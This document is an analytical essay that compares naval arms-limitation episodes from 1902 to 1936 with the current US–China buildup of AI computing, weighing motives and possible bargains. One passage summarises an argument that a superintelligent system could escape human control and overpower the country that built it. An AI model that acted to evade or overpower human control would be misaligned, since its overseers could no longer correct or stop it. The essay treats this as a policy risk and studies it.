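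Britain had trade and loans at stake in both Chile and Argentina. The encyclopedia entry *May Pacts (1902)* recounts that Britain persuaded the two countries to negotiate, and that the agreements they signed on 28 May set a rough parity between their fleets and a procedure for settling their border. In the naval agreement, reprinted by an American law journal as *Convention between Chile and the Argentine Republic* (1907), both governments gave up the ships they had on order and promised to reduce their fleets. For five years, neither would add to its navy without giving the other eighteen months' notice. Since a large warship took about two years to build, each would have more than three years' warning. In the worked example, slow detection undermines a limit more than anything else, and the notice clause almost eliminated that problem.

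The pacts had opponents in both countries. The Chilean pamphlet *La Paz Chileno-Arjentina* prints the pacts with material on the attempts to obstruct them in parliament. In Argentina, the hard-liner Estanislao Zeballos lost the argument to supporters of former president Bartolomé Mitre. Both governments wanted the treaty and got it approved.

In January 1903 a further document, *Agreement concluded and signed between the Argentine Republic and Chile*, put the limits into effect. Each side sold two ships that were still under construction, and together they disarmed three older ones. They were lucky to find buyers, because a half-built warship is much harder to give up when nobody wants it. Japan, which was close to war with Russia, bought the Argentine pair, and Britain bought the Chilean pair to keep Russia from getting them.

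Debt also pushed Argentina and Chile towards a deal, and King Edward VII, as arbitrator, had settled their border in November 1902. The treaty may therefore have confirmed a peace that was coming anyway. The two countries did not resume their naval race when the treaty's five-year term ended. This suggests that their dispute had driven the buildup and that the arbitration did at least as much as the naval limits to end it.

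### Brazil's battleships

Brazil started the next race. According to Argentina's Centro Naval, a naval officers' association, a Brazilian decree of November 1906 replaced three planned 14,000-ton battleships with two of 19,280 tons. The new ships were dreadnoughts, an all-big-gun type that Britain had just introduced and few navies had ordered. Erhart (2019), in a thesis on the race, finds that Brazil hoped their prestige would help make it the leading power in South America and an international power. British and American newspapers found this so hard to believe that many suspected Brazil of buying the ships for someone else.

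Brazil had a reason besides prestige, since Argentina and Chile had built up their own fleets in the 1890s. But two of the most powerful ships in the world were more than it needed to defend itself against either. Argentina acted mostly out of fear of Brazil. In 1908 its government offered to buy one of the two Brazilian ships, which would have left each country with one, but Brazil refused. That December, Bush Advocate's *South American Republics* (1908), a telegram in a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the Argentine bill for two dreadnoughts had passed and that the United States had offered its good offices over armaments. American shipyards later won the Argentine contract with help from the State Department, so the possible mediator also had American jobs to gain from the buildup.

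Brazil's refusal makes sense if its leaders wanted to rank first, because selling a ship to Argentina would have turned a lead of two to nothing into a tie. They were willing to sell a third battleship, which Brazil had on order, to the Ottoman Empire, which was not a rival. Eugênio Vargas Garcia explains that budget difficulties led Brazil to sell the ship before delivery. Argentina had authorised a third battleship in 1912 in case Brazil completed its own, and it dropped the plan after the sale. Argentina's third ship was thus plainly a response to Brazil's, and a Brazilian promise not to build could have prevented it more cheaply.

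The race ended without an agreement. In November 1910 sailors on both new Brazilian battleships mutinied against flogging and trained their guns on Rio de Janeiro, which hurt the ships' prestige. Brazil's income from rubber then fell. In 1914 Britain took over the two battleships that its yards were building for Chile, and Chile got only one of them back after the war. *Naval arms race between Argentina, Chile and Brazil (1891-1923)* treats the whole period as a regional search for prestige, which ended in the 1920s partly because of Woodrow Wilson's ideas and worldwide support for disarmament. Those influences may explain why the race did not resume, but they cannot explain why it stopped in 1914. The three governments discussed naval limits at a conference in Santiago in 1923 but failed to agree.

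### The Washington Treaty

In 1916 Congress authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers. President Wilson wanted a navy second to none, partly out of fear of the powers that would survive the First World War and partly because he faced an election amid a popular campaign for preparedness. By 1921 the war was over, Japan was carrying out a large naval programme, Britain was about to start another, and American voters wanted lower taxes. Senator William Borah proposed talks with Britain and Japan on cutting naval construction, and in May 1921 the Senate backed him by 74 votes to none.

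The secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference that November by offering to scrap thirty American capital ships, half of them unfinished. Congress might well have refused to pay for the unfinished ones anyway. Like the Pentagon officials who accepted limits on ABMs in 1969, he was trading away weapons he might never have had. The offer was still worth something to Britain and Japan, because they could not be sure what Congress would do if they kept building.

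The treaty of February 1922 gave the United States, Britain and Japan battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Japan had wanted a fleet 70 percent the size of America's, rather than 60 percent. Its planners believed that an attacking fleet needed one and a half times the defender's strength. The Americans would have 1.43 times Japan's strength at 70 percent and 1.67 times at 60 percent. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60 percent, so Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes held out for that figure.

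In compensation, the United States agreed not to fortify the Philippines or Guam, and Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, so an American fleet would have to fight Japan far from any well-defended base. If that fleet lost a tenth of its strength on the long voyage, its ratio to the Japanese fleet would fall from 1.67 to 1.5, the level that Japanese planners thought an attacker needed. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap.

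Each government gained something at home. President Harding could offer savings and a diplomatic success after the Senate had rejected the League of Nations. Britain, deep in war debt, avoided a race against a richer country, though it had to give up its alliance with Japan. Japan's navy was taking about a third of the national budget. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, thought that Japan could not afford to race the United States and that a treaty would restrain the Americans more than the Japanese. He had the authority to overrule the navy's own expert at the conference, Katō Kanji, who insisted on 70 percent.

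The treaty also left the shipyards with work. Each of the three navies converted unfinished or surplus hulls into aircraft carriers, and they built many large cruisers because the treaty did not limit their number. This substitute work made the limit easier to accept and moved part of the competition into cruisers. Battleships took about three years to build in yards that foreigners could watch, so the monitoring problem that Coe and Vaynman stress was small.

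The arrangement lost support in Japan first. At London in 1930 the powers extended limits to cruisers, and Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted less than his naval staff demanded. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the next year. Katō Kanji's allies then forced many treaty supporters out of the navy. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of another conference after failing to win parity.

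American domestic politics had meanwhile given the treaty's Japanese opponents a useful argument. In 1933 President Roosevelt put $238 million of public works money into 32 new warships, largely to create jobs. The ships were within the treaty limits, but a Japanese admiral who wanted a larger budget could point to them as a threat, just as British admirals had pointed to the contract that was supposed to keep men at work in Danzig.

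### What four cases can show

| | Germany and Britain | Argentina and Chile | Brazil and its neighbours | Washington powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main motives | World power and support for the monarchy in Germany; fear of Germany in Britain | Fear of war over the border | Prestige in Brazil; fear of Brazil in Argentina | Fear of one another, mixed with national rank |
| Offer | Fewer ships for neutrality; later a pause | Rough parity and arbitration | Sale of one ship to Argentina | Ratios and limits on Pacific bases |
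| Who could block it at home | Tirpitz, through the Kaiser | Opponents in both parliaments | Brazil's leaders, who wanted the ships | The US Senate and the Japanese navy |
| Outcome | No limit | Limit held for its term | No limit | Limit held until 1936 |
| Rival explanation | Britain's lead; the army's need for money | Debt; a settled border | Falling export income; war in Europe | War debts; later, Japan's plans in China |

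The people who wanted a limit had authority over those who wanted ships in both successful cases, but not in Germany or Brazil. But in the successful cases, all the governments involved were also short of money when they signed, and each naval treaty came with a settlement of political disputes.

Four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. A factor that has nothing to do with success, and is equally likely to be present or absent in each case, still has a one in sixteen chance of matching all four outcomes. A historian who considers ten such factors has nearly an even chance of finding at least one that matches.

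Historians also know these cases well because the governments left many records of their offers and refusals, which rivals who never discuss limits do not. *To Arms Control or Not* compares the Cold War nuclear race with the naval rivalry between Britain and France in the nineteenth century, in which neither side tried arms diplomacy. It concludes that governments negotiate over arms when they treat the arms race as part of their wider political relationship. The treaties of 1902 and 1922 fit that conclusion. So does the Haldane mission, although there the link to wider politics made a deal impossible.

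Japan's navy accepted a ratio of 60 percent in 1922 and rejected it in 1934, which offers a closer comparison than any two of the four cases. The American fleet was not the obvious reason for the change, because Congress had left it below its treaty limits for most of the intervening years. The Japanese navy's leadership had changed, which favours a domestic explanation. But the Japanese army had also seized Manchuria in 1931, and a government planning to expand in China had more reason to expect a war with the United States and to want a fleet that could win it.

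## What drives the expansion of computing for AI

Company boards decide most of the spending on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI systems. Governments influence those decisions through permits, contracts and rules about who may buy chips. Nobody can accept or reject a limit on the whole buildup, as the Japanese navy's leaders could with a ratio for their fleet. The motives behind the buildup may therefore be a government's, a company's or both.

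### How large the buildup is

In October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on buildings and equipment that year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) puts their third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Some of this spending has little to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but AI accounts for most of the recent growth. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024.

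Most of these chips go to the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, based partly on customs records, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) groups compute by owner instead of location. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, while five American companies (the four above and Oracle) owned over 70 percent.

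The ownership count leaves out chips smuggled into China and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, by the end of 2025. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. The total was therefore about 20 million, and China's recorded share was about 1 million. Adding the smuggled chips raises China's share to about 8 percent. Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents would put China's share between 6 and 12 percent.

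China is closer to the United States in AI spending than in chip production. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports a forecast by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that 13 listed Chinese companies would spend 932 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, about double the 2025 figure. Rhodium puts China's build-out at 15 to 20 percent of the American level. For 2025, BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites a Rhodium estimate that American companies had invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese companies. If the two estimates measure the same thing, China is catching up in spending. But American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

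There are four main explanations for the buildup, and each predicts something different about what would happen if China cut back.

| Explanation | Who wants more compute | What American spending would do if China's halved |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a rival | Officials who think the leader in AI will dominate | Fall |
| Domestic politics | Companies seeking contracts and looser rules, and politicians who help them | Change little, though the companies would lose a useful argument |
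| Prestige | Governments that want higher standing | Fall if they want to rank first, change little if they just want to own data centres |
| Profit | Companies competing for customers | Change little |

### Fear that the leader will dominate

Some American officials and researchers think that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will gain what they call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that no rival can ever close. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history of American policy, finds the idea in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's early work, where it was unrelated to great-power rivalry. Officials in Washington later applied it to China. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them.

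In 2024 a congressional commission on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, also quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), called it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants so that China would not reach AGI first.

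People who care mainly about the gap between the United States and China see building quickly at home and denying chips to China as parts of the same policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for denial on the grounds that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 at the earliest.

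The export controls are good evidence that at least some of this fear is sincere, because they cost American companies money. A government that cared only about its chipmakers' profits would not have introduced them, and Nvidia called them "misguided" and lobbied against them. But officials probably don't all fear the same thing, because the policy has been inconsistent. The Trump administration later allowed H200 sales to China. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, had argued that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips because otherwise China would build its own. Then, in November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in data centres outside China.

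Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that a decisive advantage is unlikely. He points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He also says that the best Chinese models used to be 12 to 14 months behind the best American ones and are now two to three months behind, even though the United States tightened its controls in the meantime. Supporters of the controls could reply that the gap might have closed completely without them.

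Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt in which the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, while China catches hares by using ordinary AI in its factories. In a stag hunt, a lone hunter cannot catch the stag. Graylin assumes the same is true of superintelligence but needs to prove it, because people who believe in a decisive advantage think one country can build superintelligence by itself.

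### China as a reason for contracts and looser rules

American companies have long cited China when they wanted something from Washington. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that in 2017 OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that privacy rules on technologies such as facial recognition could put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill on safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

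When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and brought it into every proposal, including one to let companies train AI on copyrighted work. Anthropic says the United States must restrict chip exports to win the race with China, while Nvidia says the country must export more. Each position suits the company's interests, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to supply them.

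Government contracts are too small to explain the buildup. Palantir, a defence contractor, won contracts worth up to $10 billion, but the Pentagon's entire AI budget request for 2024 was $1.8 billion, about a quarter of one percent of what the four largest spenders expected to invest in 2026. Looser rules probably matter more. In its Action Plan, the administration promised faster approval of data centres and fewer obstacles from state laws, which makes building cheaper for companies that already want to build.

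Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, goes further and calls the race to AGI between the United States and China a "dangerous fiction". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He considers the story dangerous because it could come true. If Chinese leaders see the United States seeking permanent superiority, they may decide they have to race too, and a security dilemma would then have begun with the mistaken belief that China was already racing.

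Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on the research behind the Transformer article, so the two are not independent sources. Their evidence is strongest on how companies have invoked the race when lobbying. Showing that the race is a fiction requires evidence about China, whose government might be racing even if American companies exaggerated the race for their own reasons.

### What Beijing wants from AI

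In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, set out the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy. Its goal was for intelligent devices and software agents to be in use across more than 70 percent of the economy's target areas by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the document. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This cautious wording suggests that the government was not staking its future on AGI.

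China's official plans are weak evidence of its motives, for the same reason that Vajpayee's letter to Clinton was weak evidence of India's. Beijing would have little reason to announce a secret sprint to AGI, so its actions are more informative. According to Transformer, it has made no concerted effort to bring the country's compute under central control, which a state programme to build AGI would probably need. It has also required Chinese companies to get approval before they buy H200s. Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had sold them none by the spring of 2026.

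A government rushing to build AGI would want all the chips it could get, but one that feared dependence on the United States might turn down American chips so that its own chip industry would have customers. American policy has strengthened that fear. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. After the November restrictions, it considered moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Part of China's buildup is therefore a response to the United States, but more to American export controls than to the number of American data centres.

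Several Chinese executives, including the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they are pursuing AGI, but money is a problem for them. Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*, quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". Rhodium estimates that revenue from the 13 companies' AI labs covers less than 8 percent of what the companies are spending this year. If Beijing thought AGI would settle the contest with the United States, it could fund DeepSeek. It has not done so on the necessary scale, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, although a chip shortage would limit what the money could achieve.

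The United States may still have reason to worry about a China that is not racing to AGI. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the same congressional commission that proposed the Manhattan Project, describes how Chinese companies release cheap models that anyone can modify. Developers around the world adopt and improve them, which attracts more users. By March 2026 they had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. An American official might reasonably see this as a threat to American companies and influence, but a bigger data centre for training AGI would not be an obvious way to counter it.

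### Companies racing one another

Executives who approve spending on AI computing usually give commercial reasons for it. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that spending too little on AI was a much greater risk than spending too much. A company can use surplus data centres later or rent them out, but it may lose its customers to a competitor if it builds too few.

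There are customers for the computing being built. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48 percent. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the companies developing the most advanced models. That fits a business selling computing to many kinds of customers better than it fits a national project to reach AGI first.

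In their most recent quarter, however, the four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion, which was $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. The others drew on reserves or raised money, so shareholders and lenders increasingly influence how long the buildup continues. In a November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big builders to announce a spending cut within six months.

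Chinese companies are under similar pressure. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports that Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and that its free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell to minus 69 billion yuan. Alibaba sold new shares worth $10 billion in August to help pay for data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Graylin thinks Chinese AI companies put far more effort into competing with one another than with the United States.

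If Microsoft builds because Google does, it is responding to an American rival, but for the United States as a whole the motive is domestic, because it does not depend on what China builds. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly claims that the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

### Would American spending fall if China's did?

China has not made a large cut in its computing that would test whether American companies would slow down in response, but American export controls have had a partly similar effect. Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute has fallen. American companies sped up their spending during the same period. If they were building mainly to stay ahead of China, their growing lead should have given them a reason to slow down.

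This evidence has the same weakness as any test based on a rival's unilateral cut, since even a state that fears its rival may keep building after the rival cuts back. China's companies were also still adding compute, and a lead in chips would not have reassured Americans who fear a sudden breakthrough.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed well and had reportedly cost under $6 million to train. A week later Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value in a day, according to *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). (The paper includes a disclosure that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote this part, but newspapers reported the same figure at the time.) Investors evidently expected cheap Chinese models to reduce the demand for chips. If they had thought American companies were buying chips out of fear of China,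 a stronger China should have made them expect more sales. Within two weeks Alphabet and Amazon announced large increases in spending, which could have been a response to DeepSeek, to each other or to their customers.

Competition between American companies could also magnify a small reaction to China. Suppose that each of four American companies spends $60 billion to serve its existing customers, plus 20 cents for every dollar that its three American competitors spend and 10 cents for every dollar that Chinese companies spend. If Chinese companies spend $140 billion, each American company ends up spending $185 billion.

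| Chinese spending | Each American company's spending | Total for the four |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 185 | 740 |
| 70 | 167.5 | 670 |
| 0 | 150 | 600 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, American spending falls by 70 when Chinese spending falls by 70. Only 28 of that is a direct reaction to China (7 for each company). The other 42 comes from American companies reacting to one another's cuts. If the companies ignored China, their total would stay the same whatever China did. But the example shows that a board could truthfully say it mostly watches its American competitors and still be part of a buildup that a Chinese cut would noticeably shrink.

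The evidence so far suggests that the companies react little to China directly. Washington probably reacts more, since officials cite China when they restrict chip sales or speed up permits. If China's effort visibly shrank, some of that help would be harder to justify, but the companies would still have customers to serve and competitors to beat.

### National programmes and idle data centres

Prestige is easier to see as a motive in countries that have little chance of leading. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centres. The next month, as France prepared to host an AI summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment and described it as the French equivalent of Stargate. India's government approved a national AI mission in March 2024 at a cost of about $1.25 billion, much of it for computing that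 local companies and researchers could share.

Dodge and Hochberg write that a great power will need its own advanced AI. Sagan's norms model describes a similar belief about nuclear weapons, but Dodge and Hochberg give economic and military reasons for theirs. A government may also want domestic data centres so that no foreign supplier can cut it off. Such programmes explain little of the world's total compute, because about 82 percent of the compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and China.

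In China, local governments have built data centres for which there was little demand. The national programme Eastern Data, Western Computing puts data centres in the western provinces, where power is cheap. Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025) reports that in 2023, a year into the programme, China had 633 large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres. Local officials and investors then rushed to add centres for AI. In March 2025, *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of the newly built computing capacity was unused.

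These centres fit the prestige explanation better than most American ones do, because a builder that wanted a symbol would not mind much if the machines stood idle. But local officials also hoped for promotion, and property developers hoped for subsidies and cheap power. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes state venture money rushing into AI faster than the industry can absorb it, and compares this with how Beijing built up its solar panel and electric car industries. Some of the investment in those industries looked wasteful at first but helped create world-leading companies.

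The idle centres show how construction driven by domestic motives can look like a threat to a rival country. Many of China's new data centres were in the wrong places or had chips unsuited to training large models, and Chinese developers were renting Nvidia chips in South-east Asia because they could not get enough good ones at home. An American analyst who counted the hundreds of new projects might still have inferred a national drive for AGI.

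### Sincere fear and self-interest together

Transformer concedes that some people who talk about a race with China believe what they say, but it says others want contracts, looser rules or profits. The same person can have both kinds of motive. Aschenbrenner published his warning about China in 2024 and soon afterwards started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres, which Transformer says now manages over $1.5 billion. A critic can say that he profits from spreading the fear, and a defender can reply that an investor who stakes money on a forecast probably believes it.

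It is harder to tell what drives Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He later argued that democracies should keep the lead in AI by restricting China's access to chips. He may have changed his mind as AI improved, or running an AI company may have made the race look more necessary. A Chinese negotiator needs to know whether Anthropic would buy fewer chips if Chinese companies did. Knowing which explanation is right would not help much, because even a sincere executive might keep buying chips to satisfy investors.

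Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue that technology races reflect a political conflict, and they reject the choice between fear and domestic politics as explanations. They draw on Colin Gray's view that arms races were about politics. The United States and China want different world orders, and both see AI as a way to gain the power to shape the world order. Because Dodge and Hochberg consider China a revisionist state, they see American fear of it as justified, not as the product of a security dilemma.

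This view explains why the rivalry covers trade, Taiwan and chips as well as AI, but it explains the companies' spending less well. Amazon sells cloud services to banks and shops, which would want them even if Washington and Beijing agreed about world order. Dodge and Hochberg also complain that the Trump administration mentioned China only twice in its AI Action Plan and barely discussed China's political aims. (Graylin wrongly says the plan does not mention China at all.) If a conflict over world order were the main reason for the American buildup, the administration would probably have written more about China in its official plan. OpenAI, which was seeking rules and permits, mentioned China far more often.

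### When voters want fewer data centres

Domestic politics can also hold back a buildup. In August 2026 Texas paused approvals of data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local disputes, found that opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents complained about noise, water use and the price of electricity.

For an official who answers to such residents, the domestic benefit of building is negative. In the worked example, when this benefit (d) is −3, a state does better by holding back whether or not its rival builds, so the rival has no reason to offer anything in return. But the people who object to a data centre do not control the whole national programme. A company that cannot build in one place can apply in another, so local opposition may move or delay projects more than it reduces their number.

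Companies can also cite the race with China to counter these opponents. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, has claimed that China is using propaganda to try to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. If legislators accept that argument and override local objections, fear of China will lead to more data centres in America, even though the companies wanted them for other reasons.

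## What a bargain over AI computing would require

People want AI compute for different reasons, so a deal to limit it would have to offer different things to everyone who could block it. An American official who fears China might accept a limit if China accepted one too. A cloud company with customers waiting would care more whether its competitors faced the same limit, and a governor who wants construction jobs might not care who else was limited. Each government would also need a way to check that the other was complying.

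### Matching limits for unequal rivals

If each side is building because it fears the other, a bargain needs matching limits, but it is hard to say which limits would match. By Epoch AI's estimates, five American companies together owned roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and all Chinese companies together owned about 1 million, not counting smuggled chips. The table shows how many millions of H100-equivalents each side would have under some simple rules.

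| Rule | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 14 | 1 |
| Each side gives up half | 7 | 0.5 |
| Each side gives up 1 million | 13 | 0 |
| Equal ceiling of 3 million | 3 | Up to 3 |

A freeze or a proportional cut would keep China at a fourteenth of the American level. Many Japanese officers found even the three-fifths ratio of the Washington Treaty humiliating. An equal ceiling would require the American companies to give up most of their chips while allowing China to triple its own.

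The two governments could instead limit the largest projects. Suppose neither country may use more than 300,000 H100-equivalents to train a single AI system. Each owns enough chips to exceed that limit, so each would give something up, but the remaining chips could keep serving customers. Such a limit would suit governments that fear only a sudden breakthrough by the other.

It would not suit a government that wants to stay ahead. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describes the "substantial lead" of American AI companies as the country's shield. If Washington will accept only a lead and Beijing will accept only equality, the bargaining range is empty. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian argues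 in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is catching up. One is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although its AI companies are short of advanced chips, not power. Qian is probably right that extra power would not help China much during a slowdown of a few months, but under a ten-year treaty China might have time to build the chips as well.

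Washington could also offer to relax its export controls, which Beijing resents. In December 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused unnamed countries of building a "technological iron curtain". But relaxing some controls would be worth more to China than relaxing others. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, so permission to buy more of them would be poor compensation. Permission to rent advanced chips in other countries might be worth more. *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026) says that the latest restrictions, which cover such rentals, have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models. But allowing rentals would also give China more compute, which American officials fear.

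### Recognition, jobs and sales

A government that builds for prestige might accept recognition instead. Direct talks with Washington already give China some recognition as the other leading AI power. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes Guo linking those talks to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". But unlike the Soviet Union in 1972, China has received this recognition without limiting anything. A visible substitute, such as a joint research centre for medicine, might work better for smaller countries whose national programmes are partly for show. It would do little for a government that wants its own data centres so that no foreign supplier can cut it off.

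Politicians who gain from construction itself would need compensation at home, such as orders for power lines to replace orders for data centres. President Trump has suggested using compensation to get more data centres built. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he advised communities in November to make the companies pay them but not to shut data centres out. In the midterm elections, voters from both parties had just opposed unlimited data-centre growth.

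Domestic regulation can reduce or increase the benefit of building data centres. A rule that made companies pay for their own power plants would raise the cost of a data centre, but it would also remove one of local residents' main objections.

For companies that build for profit, the rule has to bind all their competitors. Suppose each of four companies could cut its spending on data centres from 150 to 100. A company that cuts alone saves 50 but loses sales worth 70, mostly to the other three, so none cuts alone. If all four cut, none loses customers to the others, though some demand goes unmet. If the unmet demand costs each company 30, each gains 20 from the rule and might ask for it. If it costs them 60 each, each loses 10 and will lobby against the rule. Microsoft's report that demand exceeded supply suggests that the loss from unmet demand would be large, although higher prices could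 make up for some of it.

American competition law would probably stop the companies from agreeing on such a cut among themselves, so the government would have to impose it. Chinese companies would have to obey a similar rule; otherwise, they could take the customers that American companies turned away.

### Three dangers of winning

Some writers think fear should be enough to stop a race without any compensation. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The argument assumes that the first country to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue that anyone who believes them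 should expect three dangers from a race.

One is war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear forces, that country would have good reason to attack a rival's project before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories. An American project might avoid an attack if China did not know the stakes, but then China would not be racing. Secrecy might also prevent one, though so large a project would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, which would mean a race too close for either side to spend time on safety. Spying does not solve the problem. If China can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if it cannot, it has more reason to attack.

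People might also lose control of the system, and a machine able to defeat any army could defeat the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is. They argue that rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage would require very fast progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control.

If the system works as intended, the remaining danger is that the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. The United States might then lose its democracy even if it won the race.

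James Fearon doubts the assumption about military advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that even very advanced AI would not make it safe to attack a nuclear-armed state, because the defender could use decoys and the attacker could never fully test its plan. If he is right, a race has less military purpose and is less likely to cause a war. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its missiles were about to become useless might still attack.

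The contributors also disagree about speed. Miles Brundage thinks competition already makes AI companies cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which rivals don't know what each other can do. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. If so, a limit that slowed progress without making it more visible could do harm.

### What a gain at home does to the trust dilemma

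Because of the three dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that well-informed governments face a trust dilemma, the kind of game that Rousseau's stag hunt illustrates. Each prefers to hold back if it can be confident that the other will too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

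A government sure of its rival's restraint will hold back, since 10 is more than 2. If it puts the chance of the rival's restraint at p, it expects a payoff of 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. It should hold back whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

Their model leaves out domestic gains. If racing also gives each leader a domestic benefit of d, on the same scale as these payoffs, the confidence a leader needs rises to (1 + d)/9.

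| Domestic benefit (d) | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff if both race | Confidence needed to hold back | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
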